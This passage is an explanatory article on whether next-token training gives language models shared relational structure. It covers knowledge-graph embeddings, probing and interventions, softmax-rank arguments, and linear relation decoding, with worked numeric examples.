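# Does next-token training give language models relational structure, and can it be recovered from their computation?

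## What would count as relational structure inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, without labels showing which sentences state facts or how the things in them relate to one another. Trained models nevertheless complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and they also give the right capital for most other countries. A network could do this by storing a separate association for each fact, so that its processing for France has nothing to do with its processing for Austria. Or it could have one way of getting from a country to its capital and apply it to every country. A network has relational structure if it is organised internally to handle the same relation in the same way across many subjects and objects.

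The two can look identical from the outside, so researchers examine the network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. These methods are of little use until we decide what to look for, and a good place to start is the notation that databases use for facts.

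### A small knowledge graph

A triple represents a fact as a subject, relation and object, as in (France, capital, Paris). A knowledge graph is a set of triples, which can be drawn as dots for the entities and labelled arrows for the relations between them. *Language Modelling Completes Knowledge Graph Structures* defines a knowledge graph as a subset of all possible triples, $E \times R \times E$, where $E$ is the set of entities and $R$ is the set of relations.

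France, Germany and Austria, with their capitals and official languages, form a graph with eight entities (three countries, three capitals and two languages, because Germany and Austria share German), two relations and six triples. These entities and relations allow 8 × 2 × 8 = 128 triples, most of them absurd, such as (Paris, language, Berlin). In this graph, *capital* is a one-to-one relation and *language* is many-to-one, a difference that matters once the entities are represented as vectors.

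### From tokens to hidden states

Language models get no such graph in training. They work on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller word pieces, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and the training task is to predict each token from the ones before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a text of $n$ tokens as a product of one-step predictions:

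$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Here $t_k$ is the $k$-th token, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". Training adjusts the network's weights to raise this product on the training text. When that text contains "The capital of Austria is Vienna", a higher probability for "Vienna" at that point raises the product equally whether it comes from a general rule or from a stored special case.

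The usual network for this job is the transformer. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, so that there is one vector per position in the text, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the current and earlier positions: each of its attention heads computes a weight for every such position, multiplies the vectors there by a learned matrix and adds up the weighted results. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Both blocks add their output to what was there already. Writing $a_i^l$ for the attention output and $f_i^l$ for the feed-forward output at position $i$ in layer $l$,

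$$x_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

The vector $x_i^l$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and the running sum is the residual stream. (Normalisation steps, which rescale the vector before each block uses it, complicate this picture a little.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers exchange information. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state at the final position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

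When a model completes "The capital of Austria is", it predicts the next token from the last position, whose own token is "is", the same word that ends "The capital of France is". Only attention moves information between positions, so it has to carry information about Austria from the position of "Austria" to the end of the prompt. Along the way, that information has to become something that the unembedding matrix maps to "Vienna". We can write $s$ for the hidden state at the subject, at some middle layer, and $o$ for the hidden state at the end of the prompt, at a late layer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) set up the problem this way in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. The question is then whether one function takes $s$ to $o$ for every country.

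The question is substantive only if the function must be much simpler than a list of its values. Without that requirement, the answer is trivially yes, because the network itself and a lookup table would both qualify. We therefore need candidates for what a simple function might be.

### Three ways to write a relation

Researchers on knowledge graphs supplied the candidates, mostly before anyone looked for relations inside large language models. They built vector representations in which relations were simple operations by design. Suppose the eight entities have the following two-dimensional vectors, picked by hand to keep the sums easy:

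| Country | Capital | Official language |
|---|---|---|
| France (−1, 0) | Paris (−1, 2) | French (−1, −1) |
| Germany (1, 0) | Berlin (1, 2) | German (1, −1) |
| Austria (1, 1) | Vienna (1, 3) | German (1, −1) |

The simplest operation is translation, $o \approx s + r$, which adds the same vector $r$ to every subject. In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues trained vectors so that the true object would be a nearest neighbour of $s + r$. For *capital*, $r = (0, 2)$ works exactly. It moves France from (−1, 0) to (−1, 2), which is Paris, and moves Germany and Austria to Berlin and Vienna. For *language*, no single $r$ is exact. France and Germany need (0, −1), but adding that to Austria gives (1, 0), the vector for Germany rather than German. A compromise such as (0, −1.6) brings all three countries closer to the right language than to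 any other entity, so an approximate translation can work even when two subjects share an object. An exact translation would require Germany and Austria to have the same vector, and then *capital* would send both to the same city. *Composing Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Word Embeddings* (2019) states more generally that translation suits one-to-one relations but not other kinds.

A linear map, $o \approx Ws + b$, gets round this because the matrix can throw away whatever distinguishes two subjects. For *language*, take

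$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. Germany and Austria differ only in the second, so both become (1, 0), and adding $b$ moves them to (1, −1), the point for German. France ends up at (−1, −1), the point for French. Translation by $b$ is the special case in which $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged.

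Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning distributed representations of concepts using linear relational embedding*, introduced this approach, with a vector for each concept and a matrix for each relation (later authors added the offset $b$). Their earlier technical report (2000) began with arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, wrapping round at ten. The digits can be placed at equal steps around a circle, with 4 at 144 degrees, and the relation "+3" can be a rotation by 108 degrees, which carries 4 to 252 degrees, the position of 7. A training procedure then learned its own vectors and matrices from 70 of the 90 possible triples, and these completed all 90 correctly. Paccanaro and Hinton also tested the system on two small family trees containing 112 relationships. It correctly completed all 12 triples they withheld, even when these included all the information about who Colin's aunts were.

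Only the withheld triples can provide evidence of shared structure, because a map can fit the other triples perfectly without any. With three countries in the plane, $W$ and $b$ have six adjustable numbers between them, and the three targets supply six equations. As long as the countries do not lie on one line, some map fits exactly, even if the capitals are shuffled. The problem is worse with real hidden states, which commonly have 4,096 numbers each. At that size, a linear map with an offset can typically send up to 4,097 subjects to any objects, and there are only about 200 countries. A correct prediction for a country left out of the fit is some evidence of shared structure, because shuffled capitals would give the map no pattern to extend.

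A bilinear score assigns a complete triple the number $s^\top M o$, which should be high when the triple holds. Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, represent a knowledge graph as a block of zeros and ones with one slice per relation. For the three countries, the block has 128 cells and six ones. They look for entity vectors, and one matrix per relation, whose scores approximately reproduce the block. For *language*, let $M$ be the same matrix as $W$ above, so that the score is the product of the two vectors' first coordinates. Austria scores 1 with German and −1 with French, and France scores 1 with French and −1 with German.

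Two dimensions can't represent much more than that. (Austria, language, Berlin) also scores 1, and so does the reversed triple (German, language, Austria), because this $M$ is symmetric. If every vector has a third coordinate fixed at 1, an asymmetric matrix can subtract the object's second coordinate from the score. Then (Austria, language, German) scores 2, (Austria, language, Berlin) scores −1, and the reversed triple scores 0. Nickel and colleagues use asymmetric matrices so that the score can depend on which entity is the subject.

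The linear and bilinear forms are closely related. A bilinear score applies a linear map to the subject and then takes the dot product with the object, so it depends on whether the object lies in the right direction, not on whether it lies at the right point. Several objects can therefore score high for one subject, which helps when a country has several official languages, as Switzerland does. A linear map yields a single point, but more than one object can lie near it. In one of Paccanaro and Hinton's solutions, the map for *aunt* sent Colin to a point 1.61 away from one aunt and 1.65 from the other, with the next person at 3.06.

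More flexible models do not always predict better. On a graph of 14,951 entities from the Freebase database, Bordes and colleagues' translation model ranked the missing entity in its top ten 47.1% of the time. The bilinear model of Nickel and colleagues did so 44.1% of the time, with about a hundred times as many parameters.

In all of this work the researchers imposed the form, but nobody does that for a language model. Relational structure also doesn't have to be linear. A network that mapped every country to its capital with the same nonlinear function would fully have relational structure, and a search for linear maps could miss it.

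### Answering, decoding and using

Three claims that people often conflate need separate tests: that a model answers questions about a relation correctly, that the relation can be decoded from the model's hidden states, and that the model uses the decoded information.

Correct answers are the easiest evidence to check. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built the test that *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) treats as the start of this line of research. Their test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), turned triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences using a hand-written template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for place of birth. They counted a model as knowing a triple if it could predict the missing object, and mainly measured how often it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The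 strongest model was BERT-large, a transformer with 340 million parameters. Unlike the next-token models described above, it fills in masked words using the text on both sides. On 34,039 triples from the public knowledge graph Wikidata, covering 41 relations, it ranked the right object first 32.3% of the time.

A good part of that score requires no knowledge of the subject, since a baseline that ignored the subject and always guessed the most common objects for the relation scored 22.0%. But on one-to-one relations such as *capital of*, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%, so the model clearly connected particular subjects with particular objects there. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large scored only slightly higher than the baseline, 24.3% against 22.0%.

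Even the 74.5% score does not establish that BERT-large has shared structure. Petroni and colleagues warned that the model might answer correctly for the wrong reasons, since it could have learned which objects tend to occur near which subjects. A higher score would not remove this worry. A lookup table that paired "The capital of France is" with "Paris", "The capital of Austria is" with "Vienna", and so on for every prompt would score 100% without containing any operation that France and Austria share. If the Austrian row were deleted, the other rows would not help to restore it.

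Decoding requires access to the hidden states and a probe, a small function that predicts some property from them. In *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the probe is a classifier trained to predict a linguistic property. For *capital*, a researcher would run many country names through the model, record the hidden states, fit $W$ and $b$ on most of the countries and test on the rest, without changing the model's own weights. Success shows that a simple function can extract the information from the hidden states. However, a probe's accuracy may reflect word identity instead of the property of interest (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026).

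How well a model answers questions about a relation doesn't determine how well the relation can be decoded from its computation. Hernandez and colleagues found that language models reliably predict some relations for which no linear map reproduces the step from subject to object. They also found that a linear map can recover an attribute of a subject even when the model doesn't output it.

A probe reads hidden states and changes nothing, so it cannot tell whether the rest of the network reads the same thing. High probe accuracy does not entail use, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) puts the standard position, but interventions can supply causal evidence. An intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden state or component, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. Hernandez and colleagues derive theirs from the linear map. If $o \approx Ws + b$, then to move the answer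 from $o$ to some other object $o'$ one should shift the subject by

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In their example, they shift the hidden state for Miles Davis, who played the trumpet, so that the model should name the guitar. In the running example, suppose we want to make Austria's language French. Changing the output from German to French requires adding (−2, 0). The matrix for *language* erases a coordinate, so it has no inverse, but its pseudoinverse, which undoes only the part that the matrix keeps, gives $\Delta s = (-2, 0)$. Adding this to Austria's state moves it from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and the language map now returns (−1, −1), which is French. If a real model answers "French" after such an edit, the edited direction influences its answer.

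The edit that changed Austria's language also changed its capital. Adding the *capital* vector to the edited Austria gives (−1, 3), which is nearer to Paris than to Vienna. Two dimensions are too few to keep the relations separate. A hidden state with thousands of dimensions may well have enough, but we have to measure whether a given network uses them that way.

An intervention can succeed without showing that the model has relational structure. If we replace the whole hidden state for Austria with the one for France, the model will presumably name Paris as the capital. A lookup table would do the same, because the edit gives it the key to a different row. The edit is evidence about shared structure only when its direction comes from a map fitted on other countries, so that the change in Austria's answer tests a prediction that could have failed.

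## Why might predicting the next word produce such structure?

Next-token training doesn't favour a shared rule over a lookup table that predicts the same words. But real networks don't have room for a separate entry for every prompt, which is one reason to expect them to learn something more organised.

### Fitting a large table into short vectors

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, describe language modelling as the factorisation of a very large table. The table has a row for every context (the text so far) and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each cell holds the log-probability that the token comes next. A model computes the cell for context $c$ and token $x$ as

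$$\log P(x \mid c) = h_c^\top w_x - \log \sum_{x'} \exp(h_c^\top w_{x'})$$

Here $h_c$ is the last hidden state of the context and $w_x$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The second term is the same for every token in a row, so the pattern within a row comes from the dot products alone. If the vectors have $d$ coordinates, the table of dot products has rank at most $d$. (The rank of a table is the smallest number of coordinates with which dot products can reproduce it exactly.)

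With a million contexts and 50,000 tokens, the table has 50 billion cells. If each context and each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers, the model has to produce those cells from about 4.3 billion coordinates. The actual constraint is much tighter, because the network computes the context vectors from its weights instead of storing them, and the number of weights stays fixed however much text there is.

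This compression forces the model to use shared directions to represent contexts with similar next-word probabilities. For example, "In Germany people speak" and "In Austria people speak" are likely to be followed by the same words. If a model gives both contexts the same next-token probabilities, then $(h_c - h_{c'})^\top w_x$ must be the same number for every token $x$. With far more tokens than coordinates, the token vectors will normally point in enough different directions that this is possible only if $h_c = h_{c'}$. By the same reasoning, tokens that are equally probable in every context get the same vector, and tokens interchangeable in many contexts get similar ones.

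I don't think this does much to explain relational structure, because it constrains only the last step of the computation. A lookup table that sent both German-speaking contexts to the same vector would satisfy it. It also doesn't apply to "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Austria is", because they have different next words.

Nor is the squeeze purely beneficial. Yang and colleagues suspected that the true table for natural language has a high rank, so that short vectors lose real distinctions between contexts. They replaced the single softmax with a weighted mixture of several, which removes the limit on rank. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test text, this lowered the perplexity of a recurrent network from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the text.)

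The bound on rank covers only one token ahead. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied longer continuations using a table. Each row is an opening text, and each column is a continuation plus a token that might follow it. Any table is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one list of numbers for the rows by another for the columns, and a pattern's size is its singular value. In OLMo-7b, an openly released model, the $i$-th largest singular value falls off roughly as $i^{-0.536}$. When the exponent is above one half, a fixed number of patterns reaches a given accuracy however large the table grows. In an untrained OLMo-1b the exponent is only 0.374, so training creates the regularity.

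The margin above one half is small, though. If the law held exactly for an infinite table, capturing 90% of the table's squared size would take about $4 \times 10^{13}$ patterns. Trained models are much more regular than untrained ones, but by this estimate, capturing most of their structure would take far more than a few dimensions.

### Triples as three-word sentences

Knowledge graphs are a cleaner place to test whether prediction helps with relations, because they contain nothing else. Chen, Minervini and colleagues (2021), in *Relation Prediction as an Auxiliary Training Objective for Improving Multi-Relational Graph Representations*, trained models that give every triple a score $\phi(s,r,o)$, such as the bilinear score. The usual objective was to predict the subject from the relation and object, and the object from the subject and relation. They added a third prediction, the relation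 from the two entities:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,r,o)} \big[\log P(s \mid r,o) + \log P(o \mid s,r) + \lambda \log P(r \mid s,o)\big]$$

Each probability is a softmax over scores, so for the new term

$$\log P(r \mid s,o) = \phi(s,r,o) - \log \sum_{r'} \exp \phi(s,r',o)$$

*Language Modelling Completes Knowledge Graph Structures*, a chapter of Yihong Chen's thesis, treats the triple as a three-token sentence in which the model predicts each token from the other two. The first two terms of the training objective compare entities while the relation stays fixed. Only the third, the new term weighted by $\lambda$, trains the model to rank *capital* above *language* for the pair France and Paris.

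In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used ComplEx, a scoring model whose vectors contain complex numbers, and measured how well it completed triples with a missing entity. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the correct entity's rank, and Hits@1 is the share of queries for which the correct entity ranked first.

| Knowledge graph | Relations | MRR, without and with relation prediction | Hits@1, without and with |
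|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 11 | 0.487, 0.488 | 0.441, 0.443 |
| FB15k-237 | 237 | 0.366, 0.388 | 0.271, 0.298 |
| Aristo-v4 | 1,605 | 0.301, 0.311 | 0.232, 0.240 |

Both measures improved on all three graphs in each of five runs with different random seeds, so the gain on WN18RR, though negligible, is probably real. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains differ between graphs because the graphs have different numbers of relations. They tested subsets of FB15k-237 with 5 to 200 relations. Above 50 relations, the new term raised MRR and Hits@1 by 2% to 4%, and below 50 the effect was erratic and tended to get worse. Aristo-v4 has by far the most relations but gained less than FB15k-237, so the number of relations can't fully explain the differences.

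The benefit of relation prediction also depended on the scoring model. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, MRR on FB15k-237 rose from 0.366 to 0.382 for ComplEx but only from 0.356 to 0.359 for the bilinear model of Nickel and colleagues. Chen and colleagues suspect that the bilinear model improved less because its vectors were smaller. With another scoring model, relation prediction made little difference when the vectors were short and helped more as they got longer, so a lack of space in the vectors can't explain the benefit.

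Much of this doesn't carry over to language models. The three-token sentences are used for masked prediction, like BERT's. A next-token model reading "France capital Paris" learns to predict *capital* from France, and Paris from both. It predicts a relation from two entities only when a sentence names both entities first. The data are also unrealistically clean, with one symbol per entity, no paraphrases and no sentences about anything else. And the scoring models are built with a separate set of parameters for each relation. The experiment shows that a prediction objective can improve relational structure that researchers have built in, but not that it creates such structure in a transformer.

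### Broad distinctions first

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, study the next-token objective itself and work out where the vectors end up after long training. They start from a table that records which words ever follow a context in the training text, ignoring how often. This is a small invented one:

| Context | Paris | Vienna | French | German |
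|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The capital of Austria is | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The official language of France is | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The official language of Austria is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| She moved to | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| She speaks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting each row's average from its cells gives the centred table. According to the theory, the direction of each word's vector approaches

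$$w_x \rightarrow \big(\sqrt{\sigma_1}\,u_1(x),\ \sqrt{\sigma_2}\,u_2(x),\ \dots\big)$$

up to a rotation shared by all the words. Here $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the centred table, and $u_k(x)$ is the number that the $k$-th pattern assigns to word $x$. Context vectors follow the same rule with the numbers for the rows.

The strongest pattern in the invented table separates the cities from the languages, with a singular value of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The other two separate Paris from Vienna and French from German, and both have singular value 1. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove that each pattern emerges after a time inversely proportional to its singular value, so the split between cities and languages would take 58% as long as the finer distinctions. The proof covers squared error, not the usual loss for language models. Their evidence for the usual loss comes from experiments,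 including one with a two-layer transformer trained on sentences like "The organism that grows roots is tulip". The transformer separated animals from plants within 20 passes through the data and learned finer traits, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200.

This gives a model categories but not yet triples. In the invented table, Paris is exactly as far from French as from German, because swapping the two languages would only reorder the rows. Pairing cities with languages requires contexts that group words by country. If we add one context that Paris or French can follow, and another that Vienna or German can follow, a pattern separating France from Austria appears with singular value 1.73, and Paris moves closer to French.

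A bigger limitation is that the theory lets training place each context's vector anywhere, regardless of the words in the context. "The capital of Austria is" and "The official language of Austria is" both contain "Austria", but this doesn't affect where the theory places their vectors. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also assume that vectors have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has words, whereas vectors in real models have far fewer. With that many coordinates, nothing has to share them, so the structure in this theory comes from how training works rather than from a shortage of coordinates. Finally, their proof that the centred table is the right one covers only symmetric cases, and they rely on experiments for the others.

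The patterns are harder to interpret in real text. With 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from children's stories or Wikipedia, no single pattern had a recognisable meaning. Combining the signs of the top five to seven patterns picked out groups of words such as past-tense verbs, months and numbers. These are mostly grammatical classes, and calling them relations between entities would be an overstatement.

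### When contexts never repeat

In the invented table, "She moved to" groups the cities because two different words follow it. But long contexts almost never occur twice, so a model sees most of them with a single next word. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) proves that the vectors for contexts with the same set of possible next words end up pointing in the same direction. If every set has only one word and all the words are equally common, related theory predicts that contexts with different next words end up equally far apart. A context followed by "Vienna" would then be no closer to one followed by "Berlin" than to one followed by "Tuesday". Theorists call this arrangement neural collapse, and real language models plainly don't show it.

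Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this question with three artificial languages in which they knew exactly which inputs were alike. In the simplest, each input consists of an identification number, a shade and a kind of shape, such as "768 dark-red small-circle", and the correct output is the label "red-circle". There are two colours, four shapes and 800 inputs. The number makes every input unique, and each input has only one label. In the training targets, "red-circle" is no more similar to "red-square" than to "blue-star".

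Small transformers nevertheless grouped the inputs by colour and shape early in training. Zhao and colleagues took the dot product of the last-layer vectors for every pair of inputs and compared the results with an ideal pattern of 2 for pairs that share colour and shape, 1 for pairs that share only one, and 0 for the rest. The correlation came close to 1 in some models, then declined over 10,000 passes through the data as the models approached neural collapse. The largest models showed both the rise and the decline most strongly, which again counts against a shortage of room as the cause.

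The ideal pattern comes from adding one vector for the colour to one for the shape, where all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Changing red to blue is therefore the same shift for a circle as for a star, which is the translation form of a relation. However, all eight combinations were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could use the shift on a new combination.

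The structure seems to arise because parts of contexts repeat even when whole contexts don't. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler model that adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to a fixed length. At the start of training, all eight labels are about equally probable, and each step moves a word's vector towards the labels that follow it and away from the average label. "Dark-red" and "light-red" precede the same four labels, so their vectors move the same way. The sum for every input with a red shade then includes the component these vectors share. They prove that, with suitably balanced starting weights, the first step pushes the vectors towards the grouping by shared attributes, and that if training reaches the best possible solution, the grouping has disappeared.

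Language models usually see new text rather than the same text thousands of times, so it is unclear whether they would reach the late phase. Short contexts do repeat in real text, though, and may account for some of the structure. The same early grouping appeared in the two other artificial languages, one with subjects and verbs and one with nested phrases.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for natural text. Early in training, the weights of transformers without feed-forward blocks stay close to combinations of simple statistics of the text. One statistic records which word directly follows which, and another records which words have similar predecessors and so are roughly interchangeable. A third records which words tend to come earlier in a text than a given word, so it can link a country to its capital even when the two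 are never adjacent. The models' vectors have one coordinate per vocabulary word, so this structure doesn't depend on compressing the vocabulary into fewer dimensions either.

A link between two words doesn't specify how they are related. "Austria" is linked to "Vienna", "German" and "Alps" alike. A model can still get many facts right by adding up links. For Austria's capital, "capital" is linked to cities and "Austria" to Austrian things, so "Vienna" is linked to both. This works much less well for "mother" and "daughter", because a person's mother and daughter are both people linked to that person, and a woman who is one person's mother is also another person's daughter.

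### Many answers in one vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference precise. If every answer belongs to exactly one subject and one relation, a one-layer transformer can retrieve the answer by adding a subject vector to a relation vector. When relations share answers, as *mother* and *daughter* do, the relation has to select something from the subject's vector.

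Their construction stores all the answers in the subject's embedding. Suppose there are $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each possible answer gets a code made of 1s and −1s, and a subject's embedding is a stack of $R$ codes, one block per relation, followed by a zero. The embedding for relation number $j$ is all zeros except for a final $j$. Attention adds the two vectors. The feed-forward part then computes a penalty $p_\ell = 2|j - \ell|$ for each block $\ell$ and outputs

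$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R} \Big( [v_\ell - p_\ell]_+ - [-v_\ell - p_\ell]_+ \Big)$$

where $v_\ell$ is the code in block $\ell$ and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. In the block for the right relation, the penalty is zero and the expression returns the code unchanged. In every other block, the penalty is at least 2, which wipes out every 1 and −1.

Suppose codes have length two, with Vienna as (1, −1) and German as (−1, −1). Austria's embedding is (1, −1, −1, −1, 0), with the capital in the first block and the language in the second. *Language* is relation 2, so its embedding is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2). Adding the two embeddings gives (1, −1, −1, −1, 2). The first block has a penalty of 2, so it disappears. The second block has no penalty, so it gives (−1, −1), the code for German.

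Stacking codes is a special case of adding vectors that lie in separate directions. The general form is $s \approx \sum_r A_r v_r$, where $v_r$ is the answer for relation $r$ and the matrix $A_r$ maps it into that relation's own set of directions. A trained network might have such a sum without any visible blocks. If the directions are separate enough, one linear map per relation can recover the answer for every subject.

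Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an embedding with $6R\log_2 N + 1$ coordinates and a feed-forward part whose width grows as $R \log N$ are enough. The theorem assumes one token per entity and, for each relation, a one-to-one matching between subjects and a shared set of answers. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The construction stores the facts in the embedding table and uses about as many parameters in total as a network that stores them in its other weights.

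This structure is relational in the sense that the network handles a relation the same way for every subject. But Austria's embedding is a small list of answers, and if "Vienna" were deleted from it, nothing would remain from which to reconstruct the capital. Subjects held out from a probe's fit were still in the network's training data. The probe's success on them is therefore evidence that the network stores its answers in a common format, but not that it can work out a fact it has never seen.

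Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the theorem calls for 1,153 coordinates, but trained networks recalled every fact with 128. When the researchers froze the subject embeddings at random values, the networks needed at least 512. Linear maps recovered the answers almost perfectly from the learned embeddings of held-out subjects, but only at chance from frozen embeddings.

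In the most convincing test, the researchers froze a trained network, drew new random facts, and used the fitted linear maps to calculate a new embedding for each subject that would encode the new answers. With these embeddings, the network got a substantial share of the new facts right without further training. It would have failed if it had kept the old facts in its feed-forward weights.

Mistakes followed the same pattern. A network with only 48 coordinates and 16 relations got 59% of queries right, and 84% of its errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, like "German" for Austria's capital. If errors were random, 0.37% would be of this kind. In a network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% of errors were.

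### The same probe on real language models

Random facts have no regularities to exploit, and pretrained models have many layers and process names that span several tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore tested five pretrained language models, with between half a billion and about 14 billion parameters, on 42 relations covering 4,610 entities. For each relation and layer, they fitted a linear map, plus an offset, from the subject's hidden state to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They tested each map on the 20% of subjects left out of the fitting, ranking the right token against the whole vocabulary. Hernandez and colleagues had instead mapped to the model's final hidden state, estimating their maps from the model's derivatives on a few examples.

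| Kind of entity | MRR at the best layer, averaged over the five models |
|---|---|
| People | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.44 |

These scores are far above chance, but chance is very low with roughly 100,000 tokens to choose from. Ravfogel and colleagues had compiled the facts with a language model, Claude, so they repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia text with Wikidata triples. For each model, they kept only the facts that the model itself got right. In three of the models, the map's first choice was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

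Some of that success may come from clues in the names. For people, the input embeddings gave an MRR of 0.44 before any layer had processed them. On T-REx, the maps for Llama-3.1-8B got the languages a person speaks right 86% of the time but the place of birth only 35%, and languages are much easier to guess from a name. I would expect a stored list of answers to give more even accuracy, although the model itself may answer partly by guessing someone's language from their name. The researchers intervened only in their small networks, so the evidence for the pretrained models concerns whether relations can be decoded, not whether the models use them.

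Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on about 184,000 sentences stating the same kinds of facts. It completed 99.4% of a sample correctly. Linear maps found the right answer for held-out subjects 71% of the time from the input embeddings, but 52% from the layer's output. In the pretrained models, by contrast, decoding generally improved through the middle layers. They attribute the drop to the training objective. The layer's output at a person's name has to predict the next word, which is usually something like "was". The model predicts the answer at a later position, where attention can retrieve the information from the name's embedding. In a similar experiment that gave each entity a single token, the maps were right more than 97% of the time.

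## Can one linear map per relation take the model from subject to object?

When a map is fitted on hundreds of known answers, the fitting may explain part of its success. Hernandez and colleagues instead calculated the map from the network's derivatives, using only eight examples of each relation. Much of the later work on linear relations starts from their method, though that work has changed what a successful map seems to show.

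### From slopes to a map

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", $s$ is, as before, the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer. The object state $o$ is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, in this case after the last layer. If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, $o$ is a function of $s$, $o = F(s)$. This function is complicated but differentiable, so we can calculate how $o$ responds to a small change in $s$.

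The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of these responses. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of $o$ changes as coordinate $j$ of $s$ changes. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, so the Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries. Close to one subject $s_1$,

$$F(s) \approx F(s_1) + J_1(s - s_1) = J_1 s + \big[F(s_1) - J_1 s_1\big]$$

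This is a linear map with an offset. Every differentiable function is approximately linear close to a point, so a good fit near Miles Davis would not be evidence of relational structure. But using the same map for other musicians assumes that the slopes at Miles Davis work for them too, and that assumption could fail.

Hernandez and colleagues average over eight subjects:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big]$$

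When they calculate the Jacobian for one of the eight, they put the other seven before it as completed examples. This makes the model more likely to continue with an instrument than with some other plausible word.

Hernandez and colleagues' final map is $o \approx \beta W s + b$. They added the scaling factor $\beta$ because $W$ underestimated how much the object state changes from one subject to another. The actual change was 2.5 times the predicted change for the sport an athlete plays, and 4.2 times for capitals. They attribute this to the normalisation steps, which hide changes in the size of a vector. They use $\beta = 2.25$ for every relation in GPT-J.

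### A worked example

Suppose France, Germany and Austria have the same vectors as before, (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and Switzerland is at (0, 1). Suppose also that the network computes capitals with the nonlinear function

$$F(x, y) = \Big(\frac{5x}{2 + 3|x|},\ y + 2\Big)$$

This gives Paris (−1, 2), Berlin (1, 2), Vienna (1, 3) and Bern (0, 3). The first coordinate follows an S-shaped curve with slope $10/(2+3|x|)^2$, which is 0.4 at both France and Germany. The second coordinate has slope 1 everywhere.

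If we estimate the map from France and Germany alone, then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The offset is (−1, 2) − (−0.4, 0) = (−0.6, 2) for France and (0.6, 2) for Germany, so $b = (0, 2)$.

Without scaling, the map sends Austria to (0.4, 3), which is nearer to Bern than to Vienna. The slope of 0.4 is correct at Germany, but between France and Germany the curve rises by 2 over a distance of 2, an average slope of 1. With $\beta = 2$, the map sends Austria to (0.8, 4), which is nearest to Vienna, and Switzerland to (0, 4), which is nearest to Bern. The second coordinate is now too large because $\beta$ stretches every direction equally, including those whose slope was already right.

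### Testing the map forwards and backwards

Faithfulness tests the map in the forward direction. Hernandez and colleagues apply it to a subject outside the eight examples, decode the result with the unembedding matrix and check whether the top token matches the full model's.

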